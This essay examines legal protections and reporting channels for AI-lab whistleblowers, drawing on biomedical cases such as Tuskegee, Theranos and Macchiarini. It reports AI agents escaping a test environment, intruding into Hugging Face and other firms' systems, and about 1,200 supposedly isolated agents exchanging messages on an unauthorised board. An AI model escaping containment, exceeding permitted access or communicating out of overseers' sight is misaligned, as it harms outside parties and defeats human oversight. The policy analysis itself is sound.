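A colleague who saw the needle slip can still report it. Because the laboratory has a duty to report accidents, she needs to say only that an exposure happened on a certain day and that she believes the laboratory didn't report it. The authority can check its files for the report and, if there isn't one, ask the laboratory for its medical and accident records. If the laboratory had no duty to report, she would have to argue that it was dangerous or that someone had been careless, and her employer could dispute both.

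The select agent rules require laboratories to give staff the contact details of the inspector general hotlines at HHS and the Department of Agriculture, so that staff can report safety or security concerns anonymously. The Department of Agriculture's hotline received one such report in 2024 and referred it to HHS. Such a low number could mean that laboratories report their accidents properly, or that staff do not trust the hotline or see little reason to use it.

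In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a livestock disease that can also infect people, after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with the bacteria. The university did not tell the federal programme until April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, learned of the infection through a public records request. The government suspended the university's select agent research that summer, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay 1 million dollars over this and other violations. Several people at the university had known about the infection for more than a year before the university reported it, and any of them could have told the authorities.

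An outsider couldn't have exposed an AI company this way, because a private company doesn't have to answer public records requests, and California exempts the incident reports it files with the state from such requests. Employees are therefore the people most likely to reveal that a report is missing. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who tells a government agency about a missed deadline.

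SB 53's incident-reporting rules have two weaknesses. First, developers do not have to tell staff when they have filed a report, so an engineer may know about an incident without knowing whether the state does. The law protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe the company missed the deadline, but she may hesitate to accuse her employer of something she cannot check. Second, the fine for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller developers that fail to report break the law but face no fine under SB 53.

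### What SB 53 leaves out

This protection depends on how many events the law requires a company to report. SB 53 lists only four kinds of critical safety incident, and only one of them, a model deceiving its developer, can be reportable before any harm occurs.

A laboratory that loses a vial of plague bacteria must report the loss immediately, even if it finds the vial an hour later, whereas an AI developer has no duty to tell the Office of Emergency Services that its best model's weights were stolen until someone is hurt. None of the 273 select agent releases in 2024 made anyone ill, so a rule that required reports only after someone was harmed would have produced no release reports that year. In AI, that rule would exclude near misses such as the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

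An engineer who learns that someone has stolen her company's model weights therefore cannot accuse the company of failing to report an incident. She would need other grounds, such as a broken security commitment or, if she is a covered employee, a catastrophic risk.

The quarterly summaries cover some of what the incident duty misses, because they concern risk before any harm occurs. If a company's assessment shows that an internal model could disable its own monitoring, and the company omits this from its next summary, an employee could report the omission as a breach. But the company only has to summarise assessments it has made, so if it never assessed the risk, the employee has no omission to report. The drug rules are broader because sponsors must also report worrying findings from other people's studies.

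Requiring reports of everything can make the important ones harder to find. FDA staff reviewed 160 urgent safety reports from cancer drug trials and judged only 22 informative, in a study published in 2016. Sponsors had sent in many events that the patients' disease could easily explain. California could face the same problem if it asked AI developers to report every odd output. The problem would be much smaller if the state added only specific events to its requirements, such as any theft of model weights or any escape from a test environment, because the law applies to so few companies.

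## Can staff report a danger when no rule has been broken?

Employees who think an accident is coming often can't point to a broken rule, as they could if their laboratory had hidden an accident. Positions on AI whistleblowing first diverge over what the law should do for these employees.

A sceptic about the comparison with biomedicine would argue that medical channels work because there are written rules to apply. The technician who reported the mismatched blood-test results could rely on a federal definition of falsification, and the integrity officer knew what to compare. An engineer who thinks her company's test environment is too weak to contain a new model has no such definition. Equally competent colleagues may disagree with her, and an official who receives her letter has no standard for judging the environment. The sceptic concludes that if AI staff get a channel before there are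 rules, they will mostly use it to report opinions.

Earlier American laws give this view some support. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the AI bill in a long line of laws for particular sectors, including nuclear energy and the airlines, and describes such sectors as developing or previously unregulated. But nuclear and airline workers already had a regulator to report to and plenty of rules to cite when they gained whistleblower protection. A federal commission was licensing reactors when Congress protected nuclear workers in 1978, and the Federal Aviation Administration was about 40 years old when airline staff got their law in 2000.

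In biomedicine, an authority can sometimes act on a danger without first finding that someone broke a rule. A drug company must report a worrying result in rats even if everyone behaved properly, and a review board can suspend a trial because patients are suffering unexpected harm. AI has few such authorities, and that is a better objection to comparing the two fields than AI's shortage of rules.

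### Peter Buxtun and the Tuskegee study

The US Public Health Service's syphilis study in Macon County, Alabama, broke no formal federal rule on human research, because none existed. Starting in 1932, its doctors followed about 400 Black men with syphilis and about 200 without it. They told the men they were receiving treatment for "bad blood" but left the disease untreated, and they withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s.

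Peter Buxtun joined the Service in 1965 to trace venereal disease cases in San Francisco and learned of the study from colleagues. In November 1966 he sent an official protest to the division responsible, which rejected it because the study was not finished. He left the Service but protested again in November 1968. In February 1969 the Service consulted a panel of doctors, which advised it to continue the study. Buxtun eventually gave the story to a reporter he knew at the Associated Press, which published it on 25 July 1972. The government ended the study that November.

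The rules came afterwards, in 1974. In May the health department issued formal regulations on research with human subjects, and in July Congress passed the National Research Act, which required review boards at institutions that applied for public health research money. Since 1966 the Public Health Service had asked the universities and hospitals it funded to review such research, but it ran the Tuskegee study itself.

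The sceptic can cite this history as evidence. Buxtun's superiors considered his protests, but they could treat them as a medical disagreement, and no regulation required them to stop the study. Had the 1974 rules existed then, he could have asked to see the men's consent forms.

But a channel restricted to breaches would have excluded the complaint that led to those rules. Today's misconduct procedure would not have covered it either, since the main charge against the Tuskegee doctors is that they deceived and neglected their patients, not that they faked data. They published their findings in medical journals for decades. A nurse today could report such a study only because other rules, written after the scandal, require consent.

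We cannot tell from Buxtun's case how often such warnings are right, because people remember him for being right and nobody has kept a list of the staff who objected to lawful research and were mistaken. The case does show that permission to report is not enough, because the agency that ran the study also judged his complaint.

### What each law asks her to show

Buxtun was a federal employee. In 1978, twelve years after his first protest, Congress passed a law protecting federal staff who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and it strengthened that law in 1989. The table compares this test with others an AI lab employee might encounter.

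| Test | Must someone have broken a rule? | How much harm? | Does it cover harm that has not happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research misconduct | Yes: fabrication, falsification or plagiarism | No minimum | No, only past conduct |
| Substantial and specific danger (federal staff, federal contractors, New York) | No | No minimum, but it must be substantial | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, danger clause (pending) | No, but someone must have failed to respond appropriately | No minimum, but the danger must be substantial | Yes |
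| SB 53, covered employees | No | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Yes |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, a breach of EU law | No minimum | Yes, if the breach is very likely |

According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required a catastrophe to find a "substantial and specific danger". In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told a newspaper that she had too few officers and that accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department dismissed her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court held that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. It considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

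Vaguer warnings fail this test. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), the same court found a prison psychologist's concern about arrangements for watching suicidal inmates too speculative. An AI employee's warning that agents might one day escape human control would probably fail for the same reason. It would have a better chance if it specified the model, the weakness in the test environment, and when the test was due to start.

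Chambers had gone to the press, which federal staff may do if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release. Gitau and colleagues' remark that US law has never let employees go directly to the public is therefore too broad, though it is true of the federal laws for private-sector staff discussed here.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers the danger clause the most important part of the pending federal bill because it protects staff who can't identify a broken law. However, the text published by US Congress covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, which creates a problem of timing. An engineer who discovers a danger in the morning and tells her manager that afternoon is reporting the danger itself, since nobody has had a chance to respond. If the manager ignores her and she writes to a regulator, her second report fits the definition much better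 than her first.

The sponsors may have wanted to give companies a chance to fix problems. If so, the wording could leave an employee's first internal report, the step companies recommend, unprotected. A court might avoid this result by treating the company's decision to run a dangerous system as the failure, but the employee would have to risk a court disagreeing. Without the extra words, her lawyer could look to decades of cases on the federal test.

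SB 53 also limits danger reports by requiring that the harm come from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model could threaten hundreds of people in separate ways and at different times without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

### A warning before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation used two models, one of them an advanced internal prototype. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test.

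Sayidali and colleagues' question about an employee who foresaw this soon became less hypothetical. On 29 September The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The AI critic Marcus (2026) reproduces the newspaper's summary in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols.

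The Times saw the messages, but the claim that nothing changed comes from the employees. The summary also does not show that they predicted an attack on another company. To make the legal question concrete, suppose an engineer helps run the evaluation in San Francisco in June 2026. She writes to California's Attorney General and the Defense Department's inspector general that the environment cannot contain the prototype, which may attack outside companies. OpenAI discovers the letters and fires her.

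The misconduct rules do not help her, because she is not accusing anyone of faking or copying research. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not help either, because it concerns securities violations and shareholder fraud at public companies, and OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects her only if she reasonably believed that she was reporting a violation of law. It is a crime for a person to intentionally break into another company's computers, but OpenAI did not plan the attack, and it had not yet happened in June. Her best argument would rely on SB 53, which makes OpenAI's published safety framework binding. She reported a breach if the framework promised safeguards that the evaluation lacked, but probably not if it left those safeguards to the company's discretion.

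She could also rely on SB 53's protection for covered employees who report a danger that breaks no rule. Her job probably qualifies, and the text published by FindLaw lists autonomous cyberattacks among the covered dangers. The harder requirement is that she have reasonable cause to believe the test could cause a disaster above the law's threshold for harm. Even property damage of more than $1 billion might not be enough by itself, because the law protects reports of a danger to public health or safety.

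She could reply that an agent able to enter Hugging Face might also enter a hospital network. A court should judge her belief by what she knew in June, so she should not lose just because the real intrusion injured nobody. But the court would probably want evidence that the prototype could do such damage, and she might have only a strong suspicion. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not separately protect people who warn that a critical safety incident may occur, even if they warn only their own company.

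Her letter to the inspector general may give her a better claim. The federal law that protects defence contractors' staff covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the danger had nothing to do with its defence work, or that its agreement was not a contract under the statute, because the Pentagon makes some technology deals outside the ordinary contracting rules. Courts have not settled these questions for frontier AI companies.

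The answer depends on where she works. If she worked in New York, she would not have to identify a breach, and the Institute for Law & AI says the state's law covers serious harm to even one person. She would normally have to try to tell OpenAI first, as the two employees in the Times account did. She would still have to persuade a court that a break-in at a software company endangers public health or safety. If she instead tested models for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Whistleblower Protection Act would apply to her, and the same test would decide whether it covered her warning.

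A colleague in Paris would have to describe the missing safeguards as a breach of the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI could say that the prototype fell under the Act's exclusion for research models. If she wrote in June, before Article 87 took effect, she would also need the untested argument about product safety law. In December she would no longer need that argument, but OpenAI could still claim the exclusion because the prototype was unreleased.

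The pending federal bill would help the San Francisco engineer most. It covers dangers to national security as well as public safety, so an autonomous cyberattack would fit more easily. If she had emailed executives first and received the answer the Times describes, she could cite their reply as the failure to respond. The bill's clause on security vulnerabilities would help her less, because she would need to show that the escape might expose the model itself to theft.

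None of these laws would clearly protect her if she took the warning to an independent testing organisation instead. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October 2026, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), one of them, Mikita Balesni, said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property and called the dismissal pretextual. OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It is unclear from the public accounts who is right, but a conversation with a non-profit would not qualify for protection under SB 53 or the federal bill, however serious the danger.

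### How high should the threshold be?

Safety researchers spend much of their time imagining how models could go wrong, and many could honestly describe a chain of events that ends in deaths. If the law protected every such report, an authority might receive hundreds and struggle to find the urgent ones. Drug regulators have had this problem with legally required reports. A low threshold could also make ordinary management harder, because a company that wanted to dismiss an unreliable engineer might first have to prove that it was not punishing her for a prediction she sent to the government a month earlier. Every report also carries some risk of exposing trade secrets. A high threshold limits these problems and risks to reports of dangers serious enough that they could justify them.

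This is a good argument for filtering warnings, but the number of deaths is a poor filter. Suppose one engineer knows that a faulty model will soon give hospital patients the wrong doses, and that ten of them may die. Another suspects that a future model might help someone make a weapon that kills thousands. The second warning is far more speculative, yet it comes closer to SB 53's definition. SB 53 also requires the risk to be foreseeable and material and the danger to be specific, and these requirements exclude guesses better than the casualty figure does. Federal courts ask how likely the harm is and how soon it would occur, which would also separate the two warnings.

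An employee must also estimate how many people an accident could hurt before she can know whether the law protects her, and the Institute for Law & AI worries that this will discourage reports. Read literally, the law would not protect an employee who told the government about a risk of 49 deaths, even if the company was ignoring it.

Supporters of a high threshold could reply that the federal test was written for civil servants, whose employer is the public, and that private companies have more to lose when staff send documents to the authorities. Congress has since extended the test to private contractors and grantees, but they receive public money. New York is the better comparison because its law covers private employers whether or not they take public money. If the state's authorities published how many danger reports they receive under that law and how many prove well founded, legislators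 could see whether a lower threshold leads to a large number of speculative reports.

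## Who can investigate a report independently?

A report that meets every legal test can still achieve nothing if nobody finds out whether it is true. The people best placed to find out are often colleagues of the accused. In biomedicine, the accused researcher's institution usually investigates first, and a federal office then reviews its work.

### The case for letting the employer go first

The employer has the advantages that AI companies claim for their internal channels. A hospital can copy the blood-testing machine's files the day the technician complains, and its managers know which colleagues can interpret them. ORI has a small staff and could not interview every witness in the hundreds of allegations it receives each year.

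But the hospital has reasons to hope the allegation is false. The researcher may bring in grants and publicity, and a finding against him may force managers to explain why nobody noticed sooner. Even honest managers may give a colleague they admire the benefit of every doubt. Federal rules exclude investigators with unresolved conflicts of interest, but the official who makes the final decision still works for the hospital. ORI can send a poor record back, but it mostly sees the evidence the hospital chose to collect.

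### Paolo Macchiarini at the Karolinska Institute

The Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, hired the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini in 2010. In 2011 and 2012, he gave three patients at the neighboring university hospital artificial windpipes coated with their own stem cells. He published papers that described the operations as promising. All three patients died, the last in 2017.

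In 2014 four doctors at the hospital compared Macchiarini's papers with the patients' medical records and told the institute that he had made the results look much better than they were. The institute asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery from Uppsala University, to investigate. In May 2015 he concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. In August, after considering Macchiarini's reply, the institute's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, overruled Gerdin and cleared Macchiarini. Meanwhile, hospital managers accused the doctors of looking at patients' records without permission.

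The institute reopened the case only after Swedish television broadcast a documentary about the operations in January 2016. Hamsten resigned in February, and the institute dismissed Macchiarini in March. In 2018, under a new vice-chancellor, it found him guilty of misconduct. It also held that some of the doctors who had reported him shared the blame, because they had co-authored some of the papers. In June 2023 an appeal court convicted him of gross assault against the three patients and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

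The institute brought in an independent expert, Gerdin, and his conclusion held up. But the vice-chancellor could reject it, and no higher authority on research misconduct could take the decision away from him. Sweden changed this in 2020, when a new national board began to judge allegations of fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in place of the universities. Under the American rules, Gerdin's report would have gone to ORI whatever the institute decided. ORI could have disagreed with the institute about the papers, though other officials would have had to deal with the operations.

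An AI company's investigation by an outside law firm has the same weakness if the company's managers make the final decision and nobody else sees the firm's report.

### Theranos and the laboratory inspectors

Theranos, a Californian company, claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Erika Cheung, who worked in its laboratory, saw its machines fail quality checks in late 2013 and early 2014. She raised the problem with her managers and left. Her colleague Tyler Shultz complained to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. He also told his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the company's board, but his grandfather believed Holmes.

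Tyler Shultz also wrote to New York's health department under a false name to ask about proficiency testing, in which an outside body checks a laboratory's accuracy by sending it samples to analyse. The laboratory must treat these samples like patients' samples, but Theranos was testing them on other companies' machines. An official replied that the practice Shultz described was a form of cheating. She could answer a stranger's question because a written standard existed.

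In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived within days. In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that its laboratory in Newark, California, had serious deficiencies, one of which, in blood-clotting tests, put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos then voided two years of results from its own machines. In July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors and acquitted her of the charges concerning patients.

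The inspectors didn't need an invitation from Theranos, because a laboratory that refuses them can lose the certificate it needs to operate. They could demand the quality-control records and compare them with rules on accuracy, equipment and staff qualifications. The penalty was based on the inspection and didn't require a trial over whether the company had meant to deceive anyone. But an inspector who visited in December 2013 saw only the part of the laboratory with conventional machines, because managers kept the company's own machines out of sight. The second visit succeeded partly because an insider had told the inspectors what to look for.

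No official could inspect an AI laboratory in California in quite this way. Even an inspector who was admitted would have no agreed standard for how strong a test environment must be. AI staff can take their reports to several bodies with very different powers.

| Recipient | What it can do | Technical knowledge | Duty to respond | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Dismiss managers, stop a release | Depends on the company's staff | Under SB 53, large developers must send monthly updates to covered employees who use the internal process | OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, then took him back |
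| California's Attorney General | Demand evidence, sue, seek fines | No specialist unit required by SB 53 | None to the employee; yearly totals from 2027 | Lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Office of Emergency Services | Review reports and pass them on | At least one recruit from AI policy research | None to the employee; yearly totals from 2027 | No yearly report yet due |
| Congress | Hold hearings, demand documents and testimony | Depends on the committee | None | Letters and promised investigations |
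| Labor Department, under the pending AI bill | Reverse a dismissal | Employment investigators | The employee may sue if it does not decide within 180 days | None, because the bill has not passed |
| EU AI Office | Demand information, test models, seek changes, fine companies | Its own specialists and outside experts | Feedback within three months, or six in justified cases | First requests for information in August 2026 |

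### Company boards

A board can act faster than any regulator, without having to prove that anyone broke the law. SB 53 therefore helps by requiring large developers to send employees' reports to their boards every quarter. But a quarterly update may arrive after the release that worried the employee. Directors also depend on managers to explain the technical evidence, unless they hire their own advisers.

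SB 53 requires the internal process to be "reasonable" without defining the word. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company could put the process under its own lawyers or an executive whom a report might accuse. At Theranos, George Shultz could have asked for an outside review but trusted the founder over his grandson.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 after senior executives gave directors evidence that they said showed him misleading people. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back as chief executive within five days. A law firm hired by the company reported in March 2024 that the board had dismissed him over a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how boards handle safety reports, but it shows how hard it can be for directors to act against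 a chief executive whom staff and investors support.

### California's Attorney General

The Attorney General can subpoena a company (legally compel it to produce evidence), take it to court, and enforce SB 53's fines. His mandate is less clear when no one has broken a law, and in November 2026 he tested how far his existing powers extend.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, after the Hugging Face intrusion. He served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The lawsuit relies on two general laws. One forbids unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against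 a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights shared by a whole community.

If the court accepts the nuisance claim, an engineer who reported an unsafe test environment could argue that section 1102.5 protects her because she reported a violation of law, even if nobody had yet been harmed. No court has ruled on this, and OpenAI may defeat the claim.

The investigation also shows that the power to demand answers can bring out information a company has not made public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures may not count the same kind of event, and a company need not publish every incident, so the gap does not by itself prove concealment. The Attorney General's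 office says OpenAI still has not answered some of its detailed questions.

OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

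The state is seeking the surrender of profits, a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count them differently. The court order would matter more because it could require OpenAI to change its test environments, much as CMS could require a laboratory to correct its procedures. But a judge would have to choose the requirements without an established technical standard.

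Bonta's office has no published deadline for answering an employee. By law, its whistleblower hotline passes calls to the appropriate government authority for review, so a report may reach officials the caller did not choose. The office may also send covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. In the law's text, as Counsel Stack publishes it, this list does not include the risk that someone will identify the employee.

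From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must produce a yearly report on what covered employees have told his office. The text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* calls for "anonymized and aggregated information" and sends the report to the Legislature and the governor. It should be the first official measure of how often staff use SB 53's external channel, but it has large gaps:

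- It covers only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so a backlog would not appear.
- It leaves out reports from staff who are not covered employees, even if they reveal a breach of SB 53.
- The law does not require it to state how many reports led to an investigation.

A low number could therefore mean that companies behave well, that staff are afraid to report, or that nobody has read the reports. The Attorney General could resolve some of this uncertainty by voluntarily publishing how many reports arrived, how long his office took to review them, and what it did next.

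New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has gone further in inviting reports. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes her industry-wide alert asking AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. She can already sue under the state's data-security law and will be able to enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027.

### The Office of Emergency Services

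California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports but has no clear power to make a company change anything. Its reporting portal is on the web page of its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

Under SB 53, a report needs to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. That suits an emergency, when engineers may not know the cause. But a few sentences are not enough for an official to judge whether the company has understood the accident, and the law does not give the office that receives the report a right to the underlying logs. The office can pass the report to the Attorney General, who can demand the logs.

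The office could also miss some incidents. If it recognises a federal reporting rule as at least as strict as California's, developers may follow that rule instead, even if it does not require a report to the state. Companies would avoid filing twice, but California might then depend on federal officials to share what they learned.

The office is gaining some expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, has a co-author who now works there. The study describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risk while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. It also says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. One recruit cannot do that alone, and other co-authors have joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which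 compete with the office for the same people.

### Federal agencies, Congress and the Labor Department

No federal body is clearly responsible for catastrophic risks from AI, so staff have to choose among agencies whose powers cover only part of the problem. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel companies to answer questions. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports in October 2026 that the commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. The commission would be a sensible place to report that a company had lied to customers about safety, but it is less suited to reports about an honest company with a dangerous model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements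 but cannot order companies to fix the problems it finds.

Members of Congress can look into any subject, even if no law has been broken. But an ordinary member who receives a report can do little more than write letters, as Senator Grassley did to OpenAI in 2024. Committees can demand documents and testimony, and their chairs usually decide when to use that power. Democrats will take over the chairs in January 2027, and Senator Ed Markey has promised a large number of subpoenas, according to Lau and colleagues. Their November roundup also describes a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, whose members want to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly with help from contacts in industry. A caucus is an informal group, so it cannot compel anyone to give evidence.

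Under the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the Labor Department would judge only how a company treated the employee. If it found that a company had illegally dismissed an engineer for warning about a model, it could order the company to take her back, but it would not test the model. The bill borrows its procedure from an aviation law, which also requires the department to tell the Federal Aviation Administration about each complaint. That agency can then inspect the aircraft. AI has no equivalent agency, so the engineer could win her case and the model could still be dangerous.

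### The EU AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. It can request access to the model and its source code. It can then ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

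A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers come closest to those the Theranos inspectors had, although the Act's rules on these models do not mention unannounced visits. A whistleblower could tell the office which test to repeat and which documents to request.

The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers and policy specialists and work on far more than whistleblowing. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to systemic risks. There is too little public evidence to judge how well either the panel or the whistleblower tool works. The office sent its first formal requests for information less than four weeks after its powers began, though such requests are only an early step toward a finding.

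### Auditors, embedded evaluators and advice

Outside auditors could check a company before anyone complained. Saxena reports that the pending FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo review by independent verification organisations. Lori Trahan's revised version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The EU's code of practice already calls for independent external evaluators in some cases, though it allows exceptions.

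A voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for an external auditor at each participating company, the Associated Press reported that month. The accord sets no penalty for choosing a lenient auditor. An auditor would be more useful to whistleblowers if staff could approach it directly and its contract required it to report serious findings to a regulator. Otherwise its report could stay with the managers who commissioned it, as Gerdin's findings did with Karolinska's vice-chancellor.

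In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would see problems earlier than an auditor who visits once a year, and staff could show them a worrying log without sending it anywhere. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors for decades, but those inspectors work for the federal regulator. Under the AI pledges, the companies would decide what the evaluators could see and could later ask them to leave.

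OpenAI has already allowed one outside investigation of a serious accident. In its report of 26 August 2026 on the Hugging Face intrusion, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR had the expertise to reconstruct what the agents did, but it depended on OpenAI for access. Because SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators, a company could also end its contract with a testing organisation that reported a danger or helped a government investigation.

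A state inspector would also need standards to apply. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for new AI legislation that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The Legislature would still have to turn them into law.

AIWI runs an advice service for insiders called Third Opinion, which lets an employee put a question to independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. An engineer unsure whether a test result was alarming or routine could use it to check before accusing anyone. But the experts can assess only what she is free to describe, and they cannot ask her company for the missing data. If she needs to show someone confidential documents, a lawyer is a safer choice, because the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act may cover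 the disclosure.

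## What leads people to report or stay silent?

The Theranos inspectors knew what to look for because a former employee had written to them, but many people who see something wrong at work never report it. Whether they do may depend on the agreements they have signed, whom they trust, how well the law protects them and whether anyone pays for information. Researchers have studied all of these influences, but mostly in medicine and finance, and there is far less evidence about AI staff.

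### Contracts against unwelcome findings

In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, a leading thyroid drug, hired Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three cheaper versions. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish the data. By the end of 1990 she had found that the four drugs were equivalent. Boots, which by then owned Synthroid, attacked the study for years. The medical journal JAMA accepted her paper anyway, but Boots invoked the contract, and the university's lawyers told her they would not defend her if the company sued. She withdrew the paper in January 1995, days before it was due to appear.

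The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. The company, under new owners, dropped its objection later that year, and JAMA published the paper in April 1997. Dong and her colleagues estimated that switching to the cheaper drugs could save Americans 356 million dollars a year. At that rate, the six-year delay cost patients and insurers up to about 2.1 billion dollars, though many doctors would have kept prescribing Synthroid anyway.

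Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, reported a drug's risks despite a legal threat. Apotex, a Canadian drug company, helped pay for her trials of deferiprone, a pill that removes excess iron from patients who need regular blood transfusions. In 1996 she concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some of them, and the hospital's ethics board told her to warn them. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data, ended the trials in May and threatened to sue her if she disclosed the risk. One of her contracts let the company keep results secret for a year after the trial. She told the patients anyway, then identified a second possible risk, liver damage, and published her findings in 1998.

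The hospital removed her as head of her programme in January 1999 and reached an agreement with her later that month, after specialists from abroad intervened. The Canadian Association of University Teachers, which had supported her, commissioned an inquiry, which concluded in 2001 that neither the hospital nor the University of Toronto had backed her effectively. During the dispute, the university was discussing a large donation from Apotex.

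Other researchers disputed that deferiprone damaged the liver, and in 2011 US regulators approved it for patients whose other treatments had not worked. But Olivieri's patients had to decide whether to keep taking the drug long before scientists could settle the question, so they needed to know about the risk even if she might be wrong.

Neither company had to win a court case over its contract. The threat was enough to stop Dong, who faced it without her university's lawyers. Olivieri had legal help from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors. Lawyers may plausibly have made the difference, but two cases are too few to show that they did.

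In 2001 the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals agreed to refuse contracts that let a sponsor stop researchers from telling patients about risks. That September the editors of leading medical journals announced they would not publish studies if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005) surveyed research administrators at 107 American medical schools. More than 85% said they would reject a contract that let the sponsor decide whether to publish, but 41% said they would let a sponsor forbid researchers to share the data with outsiders after the trial.

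This remedy worked because the researchers' employers were separate from the drug companies. An engineer at an AI company works directly for the firm that wants her to keep quiet. A researcher at an independent testing organisation is closer to Dong's position, because she examines a company's product under an agreement with that company. Her organisation could refuse any agreement that let the company veto publication, but the company might then give the access to a less scrupulous rival. The testing organisations would therefore need to refuse together, as the journals did.

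### What equity does without a contract

OpenAI's exit agreements threatened equity that departing employees had already earned, so Daniel Kokotajlo knew roughly what he stood to lose. Boots and Apotex threatened lawsuits whose cost nobody could predict. A lawyer could have reassured Dong that she might win, but legal advice would not have made 2 million dollars of equity easier to give up.

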